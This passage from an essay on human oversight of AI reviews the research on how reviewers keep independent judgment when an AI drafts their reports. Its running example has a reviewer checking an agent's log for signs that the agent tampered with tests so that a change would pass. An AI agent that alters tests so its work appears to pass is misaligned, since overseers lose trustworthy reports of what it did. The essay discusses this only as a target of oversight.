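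That protection is incomplete. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made an estimate from a tissue sample before seeing the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important cut-off 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and making 38 new ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three ways of forcing people to think did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

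A stricter arrangement has a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this with existing data in *Beyond AI advice*. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases.

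When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, a serious drawback for oversight that is not visible in the average. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone, and rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answer kept their answer 80% of the time. A testing institute that borrowed this procedure should therefore reopen the log when there is a disagreement, because a deciding vote can overrule the person who was right.

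### Working alone first on a written report

Those experiments involved short decisions. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task much closer to a reviewer's. Its 393 participants acted as city councillors, reading seven documents about water contamination and writing an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

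The essay score counted valid arguments and references to the documents, with deductions for mistakes. For the memory score, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could without looking at them.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
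| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 30 minutes, people who worked alone first wrote better essays on average, though no two groups differed reliably. With only 10 minutes, the order reversed, and people who got the chatbot late did worst. Many of them could not use it effectively in the time left.

The memory results are directly relevant to a reviewer's grasp of the evidence. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled about a third fewer documents than those who never had it. Those who got it late fell in between, but the experiment could not show that late access was better for memory than constant access. Zhi and colleagues tested memory in the same session, so how much people would recall a month later is unknown.

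In *Timing Matters* (2025), some people came up with ideas before using a language model, and others used the model first. Those who started on their own felt more ownership of their ideas, and their ideas were less similar to the model's.

### Answering questions about the draft

Reviewers could receive a finished draft along with questions that make them examine it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group identified the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

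The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but its results do not settle whether this helps. In the simple comparison, people who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered a changed step, but not reliably fewer than people who got no questions. In the adjusted analysis, asking about assumptions seems to have made people less accurate than asking nothing. But in that analysis faulty drafts also appear easier to judge than sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw results. Ghosh and colleagues may therefore have coded right and wrong answers backwards, in which case asking about assumptions made people more accurate.

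### Keeping a record of who supplied what

Some writing tools, such as Grammarly Authorship, log whether a writer typed, pasted or generated each passage. Such a log could correct a reviewer who wrongly remembers writing a sentence, but it is less reliable for showing who came up with an idea.

Zhi and colleagues compared their participants' essays with the chatbot's replies. Depending on the group, 4% to 15% of participants with access to the chatbot had pasted text from it, while 64% to 94% wrote essays that shared wording with its replies. Logging only pasted text would have missed most of this overlap. The researchers also looked for arguments that appeared in both, but could not tell whether a participant had taken an argument from the chatbot or thought of it independently.

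A fuller log would save the prompts and replies, along with the times at which the reviewer opened each part of the agent's log. If the repair explanation appeared in the AI's draft before the reviewer had opened the test file, they would know not to trust a memory of having worked it out. This would correct their memory of where the explanation came from, but it would not recover reasons they never wrote down. The times also would not show how closely they read, since someone may spend four minutes comparing every line of an open file or leave it on the screen while answering email.

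Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, wants authors to disclose which tasks they gave to the AI, such as correcting grammar or proposing claims, but concedes that readers can't check these disclosures. Fourie would rather have journals check the links between claims and evidence. An oversight team could do the same by sampling sentences from a report and asking which log entry supports each one.

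### Explaining back and returning later

A reviewer could also wait a few days and then explain the report's verdict from memory. This resembles the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, except that the reviewer does it alone and early enough to fill in what is missing. No published experiment seems to have tested this method on people who drafted with AI.

It would probably help memory. Fourie cites Roediger and Karpicke (2006), who found that taking a memory test improves long-term retention. Failing would also be useful, because a reviewer who can't say why the change was a repair would know to reread the log.

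Explaining a verdict may do less for accuracy. In the logic experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people who wrote arguments for their own answers mostly kept those answers, right or wrong. A reviewer who rehearses a bad reason may remember it better. The reviewer should therefore check the explanation against the log rather than the report, which may contain the same mistake.

The case for rereading after a delay is weaker. In Daneman and Stainton's experiment, a two-week wait removed the disadvantage writers had in proofreading their own text, but later studies mostly failed to find that disadvantage.

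### Fourie's case for writing one's own account first

Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, combines several of these ideas into a sequence. Authors first write down their question, main claim, evidence, explanation and remaining doubts, however roughly. The AI criticises the account or improves its wording only after they have done this. Authors then check the result against the sources.

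The argument treats writing as producing both a text and the author's future judgment. In simplified notation:

J(next) = (1 − δ) × J(now) + L(g, r, v, f)

Here J is judgment and δ is the share of it that fades without practice. L is what the author gains from putting the problem into words (g), revising (r), verifying (v) and getting feedback (f). Asking an AI for the first account of a problem reduces g, but asking it to reword an account the author has already written doesn't necessarily do so. On this view, a reviewer can have an AI write most of the sentences and still get most of the practice if they work out the explanation themselves.

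Fourie also argues that an AI draft changes the point at which people stop working, because doing nothing now leaves a plausible report instead of a blank page. Suppose that checking one more claim takes an hour and improves the report later. A reviewer who values later benefits at 70% of their full worth will see the check as worth doing only if its benefit is worth more than 1.43 hours (1 ÷ 0.7). Such a reviewer would skip many worthwhile checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a related experiment, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

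The closest evidence for protecting the learner's own work is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Fourie describes. It involved almost 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Those who practised with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 17% lower when tested without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave guided help and withheld direct answers largely prevented the loss. This supports having people work on the problem themselves, but the experiment did not test the order of steps in writing a report.

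The main objection to having reviewers start alone is that they may miss points an AI's first draft could have supplied, and may settle on a poor explanation. In the water experiment, people without AI became more one-sided when they had more time. Fourie acknowledges that waiting to consult the model loses information, and that beginners often learn more from a worked example than from struggling alone. In a persuasion experiment that Fourie cites, reasoning privately before hearing someone else's account did little to keep people from being persuaded by it.

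But an AI can still supply missed points after the person has written an account. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, with about as many arguments. Eight of the people who got it late had at first argued only against the offer, then added an average of about two arguments for it that the chatbot had also given. So the objection is strongest when time is short. However, Zhi and colleagues measured how many good arguments people wrote, not whether they noticed the chatbot's false claims.

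Fourie calls the sequence a hypothesis and says authors should abandon it if it gives no protection.

### What the reviewer could do

In the running example, the reviewer would finish reading the chosen parts of the log and write a short note before asking for a draft:

"I cleared this and am fairly confident. The test was failing because the agent had renamed a function, and the edit only updated the name. I did not check whether other test files changed."

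Writing down a judgment before using the AI takes the reviewer a few minutes, and some evidence suggests that judging first helps people resist an AI's mistakes. The note also records the reviewer's doubts, which could plausibly keep a more confident AI draft from replacing them unnoticed, but this is untested.

Next, the reviewer would ask the model for evidence that the agent had tampered with the tests, including links to the log. People who have already made a judgment tend to dismiss an AI's disagreement, so the reviewer should open every linked entry before rejecting the model's objection. The model could then write the report from the corrected note. The reviewer would compare the draft with the note and the log, looking especially for doubts the draft had left out. A reviewer with only ten minutes for the whole case could produce a worse report this way than by starting with the AI,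 so the institute has to allow time for it.

In a high-stakes case, the reviewer could wait a week, explain the verdict without looking at the report, and check the explanation against the log. The original note would stay on file with the signed report. When the colleague asks about tampering a month later, the reviewer will know from the note's last sentence to start with the other test files.
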